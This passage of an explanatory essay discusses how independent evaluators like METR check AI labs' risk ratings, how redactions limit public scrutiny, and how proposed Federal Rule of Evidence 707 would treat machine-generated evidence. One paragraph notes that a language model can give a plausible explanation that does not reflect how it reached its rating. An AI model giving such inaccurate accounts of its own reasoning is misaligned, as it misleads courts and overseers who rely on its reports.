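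But the evaluator's conclusion is also an expert opinion, and the public can check it only if the evaluator can publish the reasons. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR did this work outside the embedded scheme, but it had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

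Those redactions affect a rating that Anthropic had already given itself. In September the company reported that it had measured no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. If AI accounts for 60% of the increase METR found, a doubling of the overall pace would mean that AI alone has made it 1.6 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold, while a tripling would put that figure at 2.2, which is above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Readers can't tell whether she or Anthropic is right without the redacted findings.

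Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could show others how to go faster. A second evaluator could still check the redacted material in confidence and publish whether it agreed.

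A small team can also read only so much. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to find real problems where they have time to look and to miss others elsewhere. METR could reduce this danger by listing what it did not examine, so that readers do not mistake its silence about a system for approval.

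An embedded evaluator's reasoned conclusion can therefore replace published data, provided the evaluator chooses what to investigate and can publish the reasoning, including any disagreement with the company. The conclusion alone is a poor replacement for the reasoning. If the company redacts the reasoning, the public has two unexplained ratings, the company's and the evaluator's, although the evaluator has less to gain from a favourable answer.

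Evaluators' records may also matter in court. Charnock and colleagues note that a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If an AI company faced a similar order, the evaluator's notes might show the basis for an unexplained "low" risk rating. The risk of such an order could make companies less willing to give evaluators access, especially while the schemes are voluntary.

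### When an AI model produces the rating

Evaluators already use AI models for some of their judging. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they warned that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

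In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would set a test for some conclusions of this kind. In the version given in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would apply when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and that evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The judge would have to find that the evidence met Rule 702's requirements for reliable expert testimony. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

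Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal committee on evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In August, Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee planned a small conference on the draft in the autumn.

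The American Bar Association opposes Rule 707 as redundant, arguing that existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics fear that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, a party may already be able to avoid Rule 702's test by presenting a computer's opinion without a witness, and Rule 707 would close that gap.

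Suppose the company with the solvent tank had asked a language model to rate the fire risk, and offered the model's rating of "low" as evidence in a federal trial. Under Rule 707, the company would have to show that the model had enough data about the tank, used a reliable method and applied it reliably. It could ask the model for its reasons, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. The judge would learn more if the company gave the model the files of 200 other tanks, some of them known to be unsafe, and counted how often it rated the unsafe ones "low". The company could also reword the question to see whether the rating changed.

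If an engineer testified that she agreed with the model, Rule 702 would apply to her testimony instead. She would have to explain why the model was reliable for this purpose and what she had checked herself, and it should not be enough for her to repeat the model's answer as her own opinion.

Rule 707 would not apply to California's suit, which is in a state court, or to ratings that developers publish in their own reports. SB 53 would still apply to a published rating that an AI model had written. The developer would be responsible for the rating, and might struggle to show that publishing it was reasonable if none of its staff could explain it.
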